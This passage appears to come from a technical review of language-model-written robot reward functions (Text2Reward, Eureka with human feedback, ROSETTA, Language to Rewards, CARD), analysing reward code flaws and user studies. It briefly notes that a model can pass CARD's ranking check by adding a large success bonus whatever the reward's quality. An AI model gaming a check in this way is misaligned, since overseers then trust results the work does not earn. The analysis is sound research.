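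Suppose a robot trained on this reward stayed in front of the closed door. A viewer would write that it doesn't open the door. The same comment would fit a reward that gives too little credit for moving the gripper towards the handle, or a good reward with too little training. Only the model has the code, so it has to identify the cause, with little help from the comment. If the learning curve shows that the success rate is still rising, more training might be enough.

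Xie and colleagues report that zero-shot rewards worked well for opening doors, so a viewer would have seen nothing wrong, and the misplaced bonus would have stayed in the code.

### Why the first draft matters

Xie and colleagues found that few-shot drafts tend to divide a task into stages. For lifting a cube, the few-shot reward includes height only once the robot has gripped the cube, while the zero-shot reward sums the terms for distance, grip and height from the start.

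The revision prompt contains the old code, so a revision tends to keep its structure. In the published Stack Cube sequence, both revisions left the terms for reaching, grasping and placing unchanged and changed the ending. A remark about the last step was enough because the earlier steps already worked.

With a worse draft, the video shows only the first stage that goes wrong. If the robot never grasps the cube, the viewer can't know whether it would place the cube properly or let go. Stack Cube has four stages, so a draft with a separate fault in each could need four comments, but the test allowed two. This may partly explain why the zero-shot drafts improved less, although the published results don't show where each one failed. Xie and colleagues suggest having the model write the stages first and then filling in the terms through feedback, but they left this for later work.

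### How far the two tests go

The paper's authors acted as the users in both tests. They followed the rule against looking at the code, but they knew how the prompt and the simulator worked and what kind of remark a language model can turn into a reward. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Text2Reward as taking feedback from non-expert users, which is true of its design but not of the people who tested it.

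There was also no comparison group. Some of the improvement could have come from drawing new code, whatever the comment said. For the few-shot drafts it is possible to estimate how likely that is. Take the most favourable reading, in which all three drafts failed and all three final versions worked, and suppose that each new draft works with the same probability p, independently of the others. Replacing each failed draft with the better of two fresh ones would then produce this result with probability

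[(1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)²)]³,

which is never more than about 6%. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation. For the Ant, luck is quite plausible, because there was one trial and the body has two obvious ways up.

Automatic feedback could more plausibly have replaced human feedback in Stack Cube than for the Ant, where no statistic could have shown which way up the user wanted it. In Stack Cube, a summary in Eureka's style would have shown the grasping and placing terms near their maximum and success at zero. A model that also had the code could well have inferred that the robot wasn't letting go of the cube. The published sequence therefore doesn't establish that a person was needed for Stack Cube.

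*PCGRLLM* (2025), which studies rewards for agents that generate game content, compares no feedback, generic feedback and feedback specific to the generated content over several iterations. Specific feedback worked best, and generic advice, such as minor parameter tuning, gave smaller gains. By that standard, the first Stack Cube comment was specific and the second, about a denser reward, was generic. The experiment doesn't test whether ordinary people can write specific feedback, though.

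*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) also compares automatic revision with revision by a human expert. Both brought the agent's behaviour in line with the user's goal, but the expert reached higher peak performance. This doesn't settle the question for Text2Reward either, because an expert who designs a reward can do much more than a viewer who writes a sentence.

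Text2Reward used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to write the code. Newer models may be better at tracing a symptom to a faulty term, and they may write better first drafts that need fewer comments.

### Critique by people outside the research team

Later studies brought in outside participants, but several did not use their judgements to rewrite reward code. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants read a list of behavioural requirements and rated videos of policies trained on generated rewards. They could explain their ratings, but the study used the ratings to compare two methods. In *From Words to Rewards*, Urcelay and colleagues (2026) turned participants' written feedback into labels for individual states and trained a separate reward model on them, so there was no reward code to revise. The paper reports better performance than its baselines with fewer interactions.

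*REvolve* (2024) is closer to Text2Reward. It replaces the fitness function with people's preferences between behaviours, and uses their written feedback to guide GPT-4 when it revises the reward code. In Text2Reward, human feedback only guides revisions, but in REvolve it also determines which rewards are kept.

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, comes closest to repeating Text2Reward's test with outsiders and newer models. They hired annotators on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and collected 116 comments in 35 sequences of two to four. In five simulated settings, a robot arm attempted tasks such as moving a ball to a target or stacking three cubes. Each annotator watched a rollout, commented in their own words, then watched policies trained on the revised rewards and chose a favourite. That policy became the starting point for the next comment.

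The system rewrites the comment before writing any code. GPT-4o uses images and states from the rollout, together with the earlier comments, to work out what a remark like "no, get it to the center" refers to. It then plans the reward in stages, and o1-mini writes the code. Splitting the work this way addresses two weaknesses of Text2Reward's prompt, which leaves the model to interpret the comment and find a staged structure on its own.

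Annotators were more satisfied after 86% of the comments, and the trained policies had an average success rate of 87%. Some of that satisfaction may come from having a choice, since annotators chose among several videos. Chance is unlikely to explain why someone who asks for the cubes in a new order gets it, but it could more plausibly explain smoother movement after a request for it. The study had no control group in which the system retrained the robot but ignored the comment.

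Srivastava and colleagues also ran Text2Reward and Eureka for one round on annotators' comments. ROSETTA did clearly better when a comment changed what the task required, but the three were about equal when a comment corrected how the robot performed the same task. The second case is closest to Stack Cube, and the result is encouraging for the older procedure because it suggests that a plain correction from an outsider needs little interpretation.

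A high success rate can also make it look as if the system followed a comment when it didn't. When a comment was phrased unusually, the model sometimes returned the previous reward almost unchanged, and the robot then succeeded at the old task. Removing the step that interprets comments made this more common, and the average satisfaction score on comments that depended on context fell from 80% to 68%.

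The policy that annotators preferred had the highest success rate only 66% of the time. In one case, an annotator wanted the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin without picking it up. The annotator chose a policy that pushed the ball feebly and had a success rate of zero, because the policies with high success rates picked the ball up. The annotator cared more about the pushing than about the ball's final position, but the reward had set an exact target point.

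The annotators could phrase their comments freely, but not ask for everything. In the ball tasks, they were supposed to avoid asking the robot to let go of an object, because this was difficult for learners. Failure to let go was also the problem in Stack Cube, so ROSETTA's results provide little evidence on whether outsiders could have repaired it.

Flaws in old code also carried over into new rewards in Text2Reward. In one sequence, a reward set the gripper's target 0.1 metres above an apple, and the robot happened to learn the task anyway. The model copied the offset into the next reward, and this time the robot never lowered its gripper far enough to pick up the apple, so its success rate was zero. The annotator who watched the earlier video had no reason to mention the offset, because the robot had succeeded.

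## Correcting a gait in words: Eureka's human-feedback variant

Eureka can also work from a person's comments instead of training statistics. Ma and colleagues tried this on the simulated humanoid, since a natural gait is easy to recognise on video but hard to write down as a fitness function. They published all four comments and five reward functions, so we can compare each complaint with the code written in response. The comments dealt with one strange gait after another, but they did not reveal that one of the new reward terms used the wrong numbers. One revision also deleted an earlier repair.

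### Two changes to Eureka

The model writes one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's written comments replace the reward reflection. Ma and colleagues wrote the comments themselves and kept them as colloquial as they could so that the method wouldn't depend on expert knowledge.

Each round produces only one candidate reward, so there is no selection step and the loop no longer uses the fitness function. The person takes over spotting faults. Each new reward becomes the starting point for the next, even if the robot moves worse than before.

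A single draft also lacks the protection against broken code that a batch of 16 gives. But the variant takes less compute, since the published exchange has five rewards to train on, compared with up to 400 in a full Eureka search.

### From squat jumping to hopping

The task was to run as fast as possible. The first reward increased with forward speed and included penalties for energy use and for joints at their limits. If the torso tilted by more than about 41 degrees, a fixed value replaced the whole reward and the episode ended.

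The humanoid learned to move forward in something like a squat jump. One plausible reason is that the function detects falls only by torso tilt. It never uses its `termination_height` parameter, so a deep crouch is not penalised as long as the torso stays upright.

The first comment described the squat jump and asked for something that resembles running. In response the model added three terms (the code here is condensed, and `obs` is the list of numbers that the robot observes):

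```
+ reward += abs(obs[12] - obs[13])         # alternating leg movements
+ reward -= sum(obs[54:56] == 0)           # both feet off the ground
+ reward += upright                        # upright torso
```

After retraining, the humanoid walked like a duck. The person wrote that the legs were alternating but the torso was very low. The new posture term couldn't prevent the low torso because it measures tilt, and a crouching robot can hold its torso vertical.

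The model doubled the weight on the tilt term, which did nothing about the crouch, and added two terms for height, which did:

```
- reward += upright
+ reward += 2 * upright
+ if height < 1.0: reward = -1             # low torso position
+ reward += height                         # maintaining a certain height
```

When the torso height is below 1.0, −1 replaces the robot's entire reward for that step, including the reward for speed. The posture component of 3.26 in the earlier reward reflection example implies a torso height of about 1.18, so the threshold allows ordinary bobbing but not a squat.

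The next policy hopped forward on one foot. Hopping can satisfy every requirement from the earlier comments, since the torso is high and upright and the robot moves forward. This gait is easy to miss in training statistics, but a person watching the video reported it in one sentence.

The term for alternating legs may even have encouraged the hop. It compares two joint positions at a single moment, so it can't measure alternation, which is a change over time, whichever joints they are. When two joints swing smoothly in opposite directions, the difference between them averages 2/π, or 64%, of its peak. Holding them apart at the peak keeps the difference at 100%. If entries 12 and 13 are matching joints in the two legs, the term therefore gives more reward for keeping one leg raised than for striding. The observation code doesn't name the joints, so this is only a possible cause. The legs did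 alternate in the duck walk, but that doesn't show that this term was responsible.

The third comment described the hop and asked again for upright running. It left the model to work out what distinguishes a run from a hop. The model added two penalties:

```
+ reward -= abs(obs[12] + obs[13] - 1)           # not using both legs equally
+ if sum(abs(obs[4:7])) > 1: reward = -1         # high angular velocity
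```

The penalty on unequal leg use has a similar problem. The simulator scales each joint position so that the joint's limits are −1 and 1. The penalty is zero whenever the two positions add up to 1, and a pair of 1 and 0 does that just as well as a pair of 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two leg terms together gives:

| Behaviour of the two joints | Average reward from both leg terms |
|---|---|
| One held near its upper limit, the other anywhere in its lower half | almost 1 |
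| Swinging in opposite directions between 0 and 1 | 0.64 |
| Swinging in opposite directions over the full range | 0.27 |
| Both held at 0.5 | 0 |

A fixed, lopsided pose still earns the most reward, even though the revision was meant to stop the robot favouring one leg. The reply that came with the code also described a larger reward for an upright torso, but the weight stayed at 2.

The next comment was about the code, and nothing in the exchange describes how the robot moved after this revision, so we can't tell whether the new penalties ended the hopping.

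### The repair that disappeared

When the model added the two penalties against hopping, it deleted both height terms it had written in the previous round. The table lists the terms in each version by their labels in the code.

| Term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, energy, joint limits, falling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternating legs | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
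| Feet off the ground | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Upright torso (weight) | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for a low torso | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Bonus for height | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Equal use of both legs | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Penalty for fast rotation | – | – | – | yes | yes |

The fourth comment pointed out that the penalty for a low torso was missing and asked the model to restore it. Someone who had seen only the video couldn't have written this, because a low torso might mean that the penalty was too weak, that the robot needed more training, or that the penalty was gone. Text2Reward doesn't show users the code, so under its rules a user wouldn't have noticed the deletion until the robot crouched again.

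A person with no programming knowledge could still have found both deletions by comparing the model's replies, each of which ends with a plain-English sentence listing what the reward encourages and penalises. The list for the third version includes both height terms, and the list for the fourth includes neither.

The fifth reward restored the penalty with the same threshold and value. The model apologised for the oversight but never restored the bonus for height, which the person hadn't asked it to restore.

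Without the bonus, a crouching robot earns nothing extra for rising until its torso passes 1.0. In the third version, the code added the bonus after the penalty, so a torso at 0.6 earned −0.4 and one at 0.95 earned −0.05. In the fifth version, both positions earn −1. The change may not have mattered much, since the humanoid starts upright and only needs to stay there. Ma and colleagues did not train a version with the bonus restored, so its effect is unknown.

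Missing context doesn't explain the deletion, because even standard Eureka's prompt includes the latest reward, which at that point contained both height terms. The prompt probably also included older messages, since the fifth reply mentions the "duck walk", a phrase that last appeared two replies earlier.

A likelier explanation is that the model rewrote the whole function each round, and each new comment named only the latest fault. The duck walk complaint was probably still in the prompt, but nothing marked it as a requirement that still applied. Editing one module at a time, as *MLREF* does, makes this kind of mistake less likely because the other modules stay unchanged.

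Returning to 16 candidates and a fitness score might not have protected the repair either. Fitness here is forward speed, so a candidate that lost the height terms and let the robot crouch could win the round if crouching were faster.

### A term that reads the wrong numbers

Most of the Eureka rewards that Ma and colleagues print use named variables, such as the position of a fingertip. The five rewards in this exchange instead pick numbers out of the observation vector by position. The vector has 108 entries for each robot. Ma and colleagues also print the code that assembles it, and counting through that code gives this layout:

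| Entries | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | torso height |
| 1–3 | velocity |
| 4–6 | angular velocity |
| 7–9 | yaw, roll and angle to the target |
| 10–11 | how upright the torso is, and its heading |
| 12–32 | joint positions |
| 33–53 | joint velocities |
| 54–74 | joint forces |
| 75–86 | force sensor readings |
| 87–107 | actions |

The total confirms the count. Everything except the three joint blocks takes up 45 entries, which leaves 63, or 21 for each block.

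Most of the reward's terms read the right quantities, namely height, forward speed, rotation and tilt. But the penalty for having both feet off the ground reads entries 54 and 55, which hold the forces at the first two joints. Information about ground contact would have to come from the force sensors, at entries 75 to 86. Ma and colleagues don't mention this mismatch, which follows from counting the entries alone and holds whatever order the joints are in.

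This is the wrong variable. Without the joint forces, the sensor readings would start at entry 54 of the vector, so the model probably left those forces out of its count.

The term probably did very little. It penalizes only readings of exactly zero, which are rare for a joint force in a moving robot, so the penalty was probably absent on almost every step.

Correcting the index alone could have made the reward much worse, because the line has other faults that the wrong index concealed:

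- It adds up the zeros across all simulated copies of the robot. The energy cost in the same function has an argument that keeps each robot's sum separate, and this line lacks it.
- It counts every zero reading, so it would penalise one lifted foot as well as two.
- Running normally includes moments when both feet are in the air. A working penalty on those moments would therefore discourage the gait that the person had asked for.

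Suppose the line used one contact reading per foot, and each of 1,000 simulated robots had one foot in the air. Every robot would lose 1,000 points on that step, compared with perhaps 5 points gained for speed. A robot that fell over would avoid the penalty, because a fall replaces the whole reward with a fixed value. Unless that value were also very low, training would strongly favor falling.

None of this would have been visible on video, because a term that is nearly always zero has no effect on how the robot moves. The person therefore had no reason to complain about it. The plain English summaries wouldn't have helped either, since they list a penalty for jumping, which sounds sensible.

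Standard Eureka's statistics were the check most likely to expose this flaw, but the variant replaced them. A summary with a separate line for this term would probably have shown it flat at zero, which would have triggered the second rule in Eureka's prompt. The five functions in this exchange don't provide the values for such a line, because they return only the total reward and a signal for when to restart the robot. Even with the statistics, the model would have had to compare the index with the observation code to find the cause.

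All five versions contain a smaller mistake of the same kind. The penalty for joints at their limits covers entries `12:32`, but a Python slice excludes its end point, so the penalty omits the last of the 21 joints.

Reading observations by number can work when the documentation is good. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a humanoid in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, where the reward code has to select its inputs by position from a list of 376 numbers. The humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward, compared with 5.92 with the official human-written one. A comment in MuJoCo's humanoid source code names each of the first 45 entries and describes the rest in order. The observation code for the humanoid in this exchange has no such list, so the model had to work out the positions from the sizes of the observation blocks.

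Joint numbers need particular care even with a list. In *Custom Link/DOF order*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the simulator sorted parts attached to the same parent alphabetically when it loaded a robot, so the joints were no longer in the order given in the robot's file. A reward that uses the file's number for a joint, such as "joint 12", can therefore refer to the wrong joint in the simulation. Named variables avoid the problem, and so does a short test that moves one joint and prints which entry changes.

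### Twenty viewers compare two gaits

Ma and colleagues then asked 20 students to compare two humanoids, one trained with human feedback and the other on the best standard Eureka reward. The students were undergraduates and graduate students from outside the project, with widely varying knowledge of reinforcement learning. They watched a video of each humanoid, in random order, and said which they preferred.

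| Humanoid | Forward speed | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Eureka | 7.53 | 5 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 5.58 | 15 |

The preferred robot was 26% slower. If the students had cast their 20 votes at random, it would have received 15 or more about 2% of the time, so the preference was probably real. Its size is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar viewers who would choose the slower robot runs from about 51% to 91%.

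The fitness function ranks the two robots by speed, but three-quarters of the viewers ranked the slower one higher. This is direct evidence that the fitness function measures the wrong thing.

Ma and colleagues describe the preferred gait as safer and more stable. The vote supports this only indirectly, because the students gave an overall preference and may have been reacting to how natural the run looked. Counting falls or testing how the robot handles a push would measure stability more directly.

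All 20 students also judged the same two robots. More viewers would make the estimate for this pair more precise, but wouldn't show whether another person, commenting on a different task, would get a similar result. The students didn't rate the robots from the earlier rounds, so their votes can't show which comment helped or whether restoring the penalty for a low torso made any difference.

We also can't tell from the study whether comments reveal more flaws than statistics do, because the two robots were trained for different goals. Standard Eureka selected its reward for speed alone, while the person steered the other robot towards upright running. A commenter who cared only about speed might have accepted the squat jump, and a standard search might have produced a natural gait if its fitness function had included torso height and the time each foot spends on the ground. A fair comparison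 would give both methods the same goal and number of training runs, start them from rewards with known faults, and count how many faults each found and repaired.

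## Correcting behaviour in conversation: Language to Rewards

In Text2Reward and in Eureka's human-feedback variant, a person who comments on a robot's movement has to wait for a full training run to see whether the comment helped. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind system that removes most of this wait by planning the robot's movements directly from the reward, without any training. A user types an instruction, watches the simulated robot carry it out, and types a correction. However, the language model can only fill in the settings of reward terms that engineers wrote beforehand, rather than write reward code freely.

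### From an instruction to a reward

The language model, GPT-4, works in two steps, with a separate prompt for each. In the first step, it turns the instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template. The template for a simulated robot dog has blanks for the torso's height, pitch and roll, for its heading or turning speed, and for its position or walking speed. Optional lines describe how high to lift each foot, where to place it, and how it should step. The model chooses the numbers but is told not to add anything that isn't in the template. When a user asks for the dog to stand on two feet, for example, the model sets the pitch to 90 degrees and raises the torso and front feet to 0.7 metres.

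In the second step the model turns this description into calls to a few functions, each of which sets targets for ready-made reward terms. The total reward is

R = −Σ wᵢrᵢ²,

where rᵢ is the gap between a quantity and its target, and wᵢ is the weight of that term. With a height target of 0.65 and a weight of 1, for instance, the term for torso height h is −(h − 0.65)². The reward is zero when the robot meets every target and negative otherwise. The model can change the targets or switch a term off, but the functions have no setting for how much a term matters.

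In *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a blog post about the system, Yu and Xia (2023) explain why they restricted the model in this way. Language models still made mistakes when they wrote rewards from scratch, and users would have to understand the code to give the right feedback. The motion description is easier for users to read and work with.

The description also fills in steps that an instruction leaves out. Yu and colleagues tested a version without it, in which the model wrote the function calls directly. For "Turn on the faucet", this version rewarded an open valve but had no term for bringing the hand to the handle, so the reward stayed flat until the hand happened to move the valve. In one attempt to make the robot stand on two feet, the model set the torso height to 0.6 metres, twice the normal height, and left the body horizontal.

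### Planning instead of training

The system moves the robot using model predictive control. At each control step, a planner uses a physics simulator to search for a sequence of actions that maximizes reward over the next H steps. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner searches again from the new state.

A correction takes effect quickly because the next plan uses the model's new targets and there is no policy to retrain. The user can watch the movement change and decide what to ask for next.

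Yu and colleagues used the iLQG planner for the robot dog because it uses derivatives and produces smoother, more accurate movements. For a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, they used Predictive Sampling, which tries random variations of a plan and keeps the best, because it works better with rewards that change abruptly.

This speed depends on a simulator that models the robot and the objects it touches. The planner also needs their positions, which are easy to get in simulation but much harder to get with a camera in a real room.

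### Teaching a robot dog to moonwalk

The main example conversation has four instructions, all from the research team. The table gives shortened versions of them and the changes to the code.

| Instruction | Change to the reward | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stand on the back feet like a human | Torso at 0.65 m and pitched up 90°; front paws at 0.65 m; back paws on the ground | Standing upright on one spot |
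| Leave the front paws to the controller | Height targets for the front paws removed | Standing upright with the front legs free |
| Do a moonwalk in this position | Fixed position replaced by a backward speed of 0.2 m/s; back feet step in turn and swing backward | Ordinary backward walking |
| In a moonwalk, the feet swing as if going forward; also walk at 0.5 m/s | Backward speed raised to 0.5 m/s; foot swing reversed | Moving backward with steps that look like forward ones |

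Only the last instruction corrects a mistake. GPT-4 had written a reward for walking backward, and the user supplied the missing definition. Apart from the speed, the repair was a change of sign:

```
- swing_forward_back = -0.2      # both back feet
+ swing_forward_back =  0.2
```

This correction was easy partly because the user's sentence matched a choice the engineers had anticipated. The template already has a blank for whether a stepping foot should move as if walking forward or back. The conference version of the paper also lists tasks for trotting, pacing and bounding, in which the instruction tells the model to describe the gait before making the robot perform it, so the user may not have to define the gait later.

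Later corrections also preserved earlier results. GPT-4 reset the reward and rewrote it at every turn, much as it did in Eureka's exchange about the humanoid, where it deleted the terms that kept the torso high. In Language to Rewards, the torso stayed at 0.65 metres and 90 degrees throughout. The torso function requires a height, pitch and roll in every call, so GPT-4 can't omit any of them, although it could still change their values. It could also omit the settings for the feet, which are optional.

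It is less clear how closely the robot followed the request for speed. The term for forward speed has a default weight of only 0.1. If the robot stood still, the penalty from this term would be 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 per step, the same as for holding its torso about 16 centimetres too low. The planner may therefore favour posture over speed, and the user has no direct way to give speed more weight. Yu and colleagues report that each instruction improved the behaviour and show it on video, but they give no measured speeds.

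### Putting an apple in a drawer

In another conversation, the research team had the arm put an apple in a drawer:

| Instruction | Reward terms |
|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Palm close to the handle; drawer open |
| Put the apple inside and keep the drawer open | Palm close to the apple; apple close to the drawer's centre; drawer open |
| Release the apple and move the hand away | Palm close to its resting position |
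| Close the drawer | Palm close to the handle; drawer closed |

With these instructions, the user is giving the robot a plan one step at a time, not correcting faults. The steps are necessary because the system does not support rewards that change over time, so a single reward can't make the robot open the drawer first and close it after the apple is inside.

No function matches the request to release the apple. GPT-4 wrote a reward that depends only on the palm's position, so the robot would earn just as much by carrying the apple away. Keeping the term for the apple's distance from the drawer would have solved this, since the hand can't return to its resting position and leave the apple in the drawer without letting go. The robot probably released the apple anyway, since the user went on to the next instruction.

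The user also told the model that the drawer was on the floor, so the robot didn't need to lift the apple. The template has an optional line for lifting an object, and someone who had never seen the template would have little reason to mention lifting. Yu and colleagues hope the system will let non-technical users steer robots, but neither conversation tests that. ROSETTA's hired annotators provide better evidence about outsiders, although its policies had to be retrained after their comments.

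### Success rates in simulation and on a real arm

The main experiment covers 17 tasks, nine for the dog and eight for the arm. Some instructions are indirect. In one, the user says it is early morning and asks the dog to head towards the sun, so the dog should face east. The arm's tasks have numerical tests, such as keeping an object above 0.4 metres for one second.

For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards and the planner ran each one 50 times. Yu and colleagues report that Language to Rewards reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, in which the model calls ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand. Language to Rewards had a notably higher success rate on 11 tasks and a comparable one on the other six.

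These results mostly measure first attempts. Only two of the 17 tasks include follow-up instructions. In one, the dog has to lift a raised paw even higher, and the other adds a second paw and then a fast spin. The 90% shows that the templates and reward terms suit these tasks, but it is little evidence of how often a correction repairs a bad reward.

Running each reward 50 times also helps to distinguish a bad reward from a good one that happened to fail. The planner succeeded almost every time when the reward was right, but was less consistent at standing on two feet and at placing a banana upright. A user who watches only one run can't tell whether the reward or the planner was at fault. If a good reward works 60% of the time, someone who corrects it after every failure will rewrite it needlessly 40% of the time. Watching a few more runs before commenting would help, and takes little time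 when no training is involved.

On a real robot arm, the system picked up an apple in 7 of 10 attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in 7 and opened a drawer in 8. Each task was a single command with no correction. With so few attempts, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. A camera system estimated the objects' positions and passed them to the simulator, which planned the movement.

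In simulation, the planner sometimes found movements that were too fast and dexterous for the real arm. A user couldn't have corrected this by typing "move more slowly", because the original functions for the arm had no setting for speed. The engineers wrote a new reward term that penalises high speeds and encourages the gripper to stay open until it is near an object.

### Which corrections get through

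The fixed functions prevent many of the coding mistakes that free-form rewards allow. In Eureka's exchange, GPT-4 picked numbers from a long list by position and read joint forces instead of the foot contacts it needed. In Language to Rewards, it names a foot or an object, and code written by engineers looks up the right quantity.

Some mistakes remain possible. The dog's prompt calls the same foot `back_left` in one function's instructions and `rear_left` in another's, and its example uses `back_left` with both functions. GPT-4 used both names at different points in the moonwalk conversation. If the software accepts only one name, some of those calls are invalid. In one printed answer for standing on two feet, the model also left out the command that starts the plan, despite a rule requiring it. A user would notice this at once because the new plan wouldn't start.

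Performance fell when Yu and colleagues removed nearly all the rules from the prompts. The larger drop seems to have come from removing rules from the prompt for writing code, though they label the two prompts inconsistently in this test.

A user can easily correct any flaw that is visible and that the template can express. If the humanoid in Eureka's exchange had had a template like the dog's, for example, the user could have addressed most of the complaints that way. The duck walk needed a higher torso, and the one-footed hop needed both feet to step half a cycle apart, which the dog's template can specify directly. A user can add missing requirements just as easily if they concern posture, position or speed.

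Other requests can't be represented in the reward. Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of something that is hard to describe in language, and the dog's functions also have no terms for noise, effort or wear on the joints. The model must ignore such a request or approximate it with the settings it has, perhaps by lowering the speed. If nothing visible changes, the user may think the wording was unclear and keep rephrasing the request.

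Planning can also hide faults that training would expose. In the earlier example of a humanoid that earns its forward speed plus 5 for staying upright, a trained policy stands still because sprinting ends in an early fall. A planner with a 50-step horizon predicts no fall at the start, so it sprints, though it may slow down once a fall comes within the horizon. The user sees a running robot and has no reason to object to the oversized bonus, but the same reward would fail if someone later used it to train a policy.

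### Rebuilding the method for trained policies

Two other teams compared their own systems with versions of Language to Rewards. Both replaced the planner with reinforcement learning and left out the conversation, so their results cover only first-draft rewards, in a setting the method wasn't designed for.

Ma and colleagues wrote new templates and functions to test Language to Rewards on Eureka's tasks. They based most of the functions on parts of the human experts' rewards, which gave the method an advantage, and generated 16 rewards in each of five runs. They acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult because the results depend on how much work people put into the templates. Their version of Language to Rewards was comparable to Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but did much worse on tasks with many variables. It did worse than even Eureka's first round, at which point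 both methods had tried the same number of rewards.

The published Language to Rewards reward for the humanoid scored 0.0, the same as a policy trained directly on the fitness function. It sets three equally weighted targets: a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading straight towards the goal. The instruction was to run as fast as possible, but a target can only represent a particular speed. Eureka's best humanoid ran at 7.53, which is 3.93 from the target. A robot standing still is only 3.6 from it, so the speed term ranks it above Eureka's runner. In a conversation, a user could have asked for a higher speed.

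The reward may also have encouraged the humanoid to fall, because it can never be positive and every extra step adds a penalty. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps loses about 3,600 from the speed term, while one that falls after 20 steps loses about 72. If a fall ends the episode without a large penalty, the learner does better by falling immediately. A planner that always looks the same number of steps ahead can't avoid penalties this way. Ma and colleagues don't report what the humanoid did, so this is only a possible explanation for the score.

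On the kettle task, a reward from the rebuilt method succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 11% for the expert's reward. Two equally weighted terms in the rebuilt method's reward encourage bringing the kettle's handle and its spout closer to the bucket's handle. The sum of the two distances is the same whether the spout or the kettle's handle touches the bucket's handle, so together these terms don't favour the position needed for pouring.

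Xie and colleagues adapted the Language to Rewards prompt for Text2Reward's experiments because building a physics model for the planner would have taken considerable expert work. They could use the method effectively on only two tasks in ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On those two, it did about as well as Text2Reward's own rewards written without an example. Tasks involving objects with complicated shapes, such as an office chair, caused the most trouble. The simulator represents the chair's surface as a cloud of points, while the fixed reward terms treat each object as a single point, so they can't specify which part of the chair the robot should push.

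## Letting software judge the rollouts

Text2Reward, Eureka's human-feedback variant and Language to Rewards all need someone to watch the robot. Software can do part of that work in two ways. It can calculate what a candidate reward would have given to recorded runs and check whether the good runs score higher than the bad ones. This takes little compute because it needs no new training. Software can also show a video of the trained robot to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. This can reveal faults in how the robot moves, but the vision-language model also makes mistakes.

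### Scoring runs already on file

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cube in a box, and six runs of equal length are on file, three successful and three failed. A language model writes a new reward with three components. Each record contains the robot's states and actions, so software can calculate what the new reward would have given to each run. With invented numbers:

| Run | Near the cube | Holding the cube | Cube in the box | Total |
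|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Success B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Success C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Failure D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Failure E | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Failure F | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Pairing each of the three successful runs with each of the three failures gives nine pairs. Run A scores higher than all three failures, and B and C each score higher than two, so the reward orders 7 of the 9 pairs correctly. Both errors involve run D, in which the robot picked up the cube and held it until time ran out. D scored 10 for approaching and holding alone, so the reward gives too much weight to these two components relative to finishing.

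The same calculation can test a repair. Halving the holding component leaves D at 7.5, tied with B and still ahead of C at 6. Raising the bonus for finishing from 3 to 7 instead lifts the successes to 16, 13 and 11, which puts all nine pairs in the right order.

### How CARD decides whether to train

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built this check into a system called CARD. GPT-4 writes one reward at a time, in a conversation that continues throughout the search. The first reward always goes to training, and CARD stores 100 runs of the resulting policy, each marked as a success or a failure. Every later reward must first rank the stored runs:

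- If its accuracy exceeds 80%, CARD trains a policy on it. GPT-4 then receives training statistics much like Eureka's, along with sampled values from the runs with the highest and lowest return.
- Otherwise CARD skips the training. It reports how often successes beat failures and gives details of two runs, and GPT-4 tries again.

In the cube example, 7 of 9 is 78%, so CARD would send that reward back. A fixed program does the arithmetic and turns the results into text, so no language model takes part in the judging.

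The published example is Door Unlock, in which a robot arm has to turn a lock anticlockwise. After the first training run, GPT-4 wrote a component for rotation, adjusted the weights and removed an orientation component that it had never implemented. CARD then sent preference feedback, which it does only when a reward fails the ranking check. Sun and colleagues also plotted the results after this first edit, to compare different numbers of revisions. The edit had made no difference to the policy, so rejecting the reward was the right decision in this case.

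In the second revision, GPT-4 dropped the rotation component, added a large bonus for success and gave the gripper more reward for closing near the lock. The success rate then rose significantly. As in the kettle example, several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Sun and colleagues removed one kind of feedback at a time on three tasks, and every removal hurt performance. They also tried a third revision, which helped on Door Unlock but considerably reduced performance on two other tasks, pressing a handle sideways and turning a tap. CARD returns its latest reward rather than its best, so an unnecessary revision can replace a good reward with a worse one.

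### What a correct ranking leaves open

A reward can rank every stored run correctly and still be useless for training. A success-only reward puts all nine pairs in the cube example in the right order, but it almost always failed in the key-and-door puzzle. The ranking check therefore can't detect an unlearnable term. The language model can also pass the check easily by adding a large enough bonus for success, which will fix the order however poor the rest of the reward is. GPT-4 added such a bonus in the Door Unlock case, although the policy did improve there.

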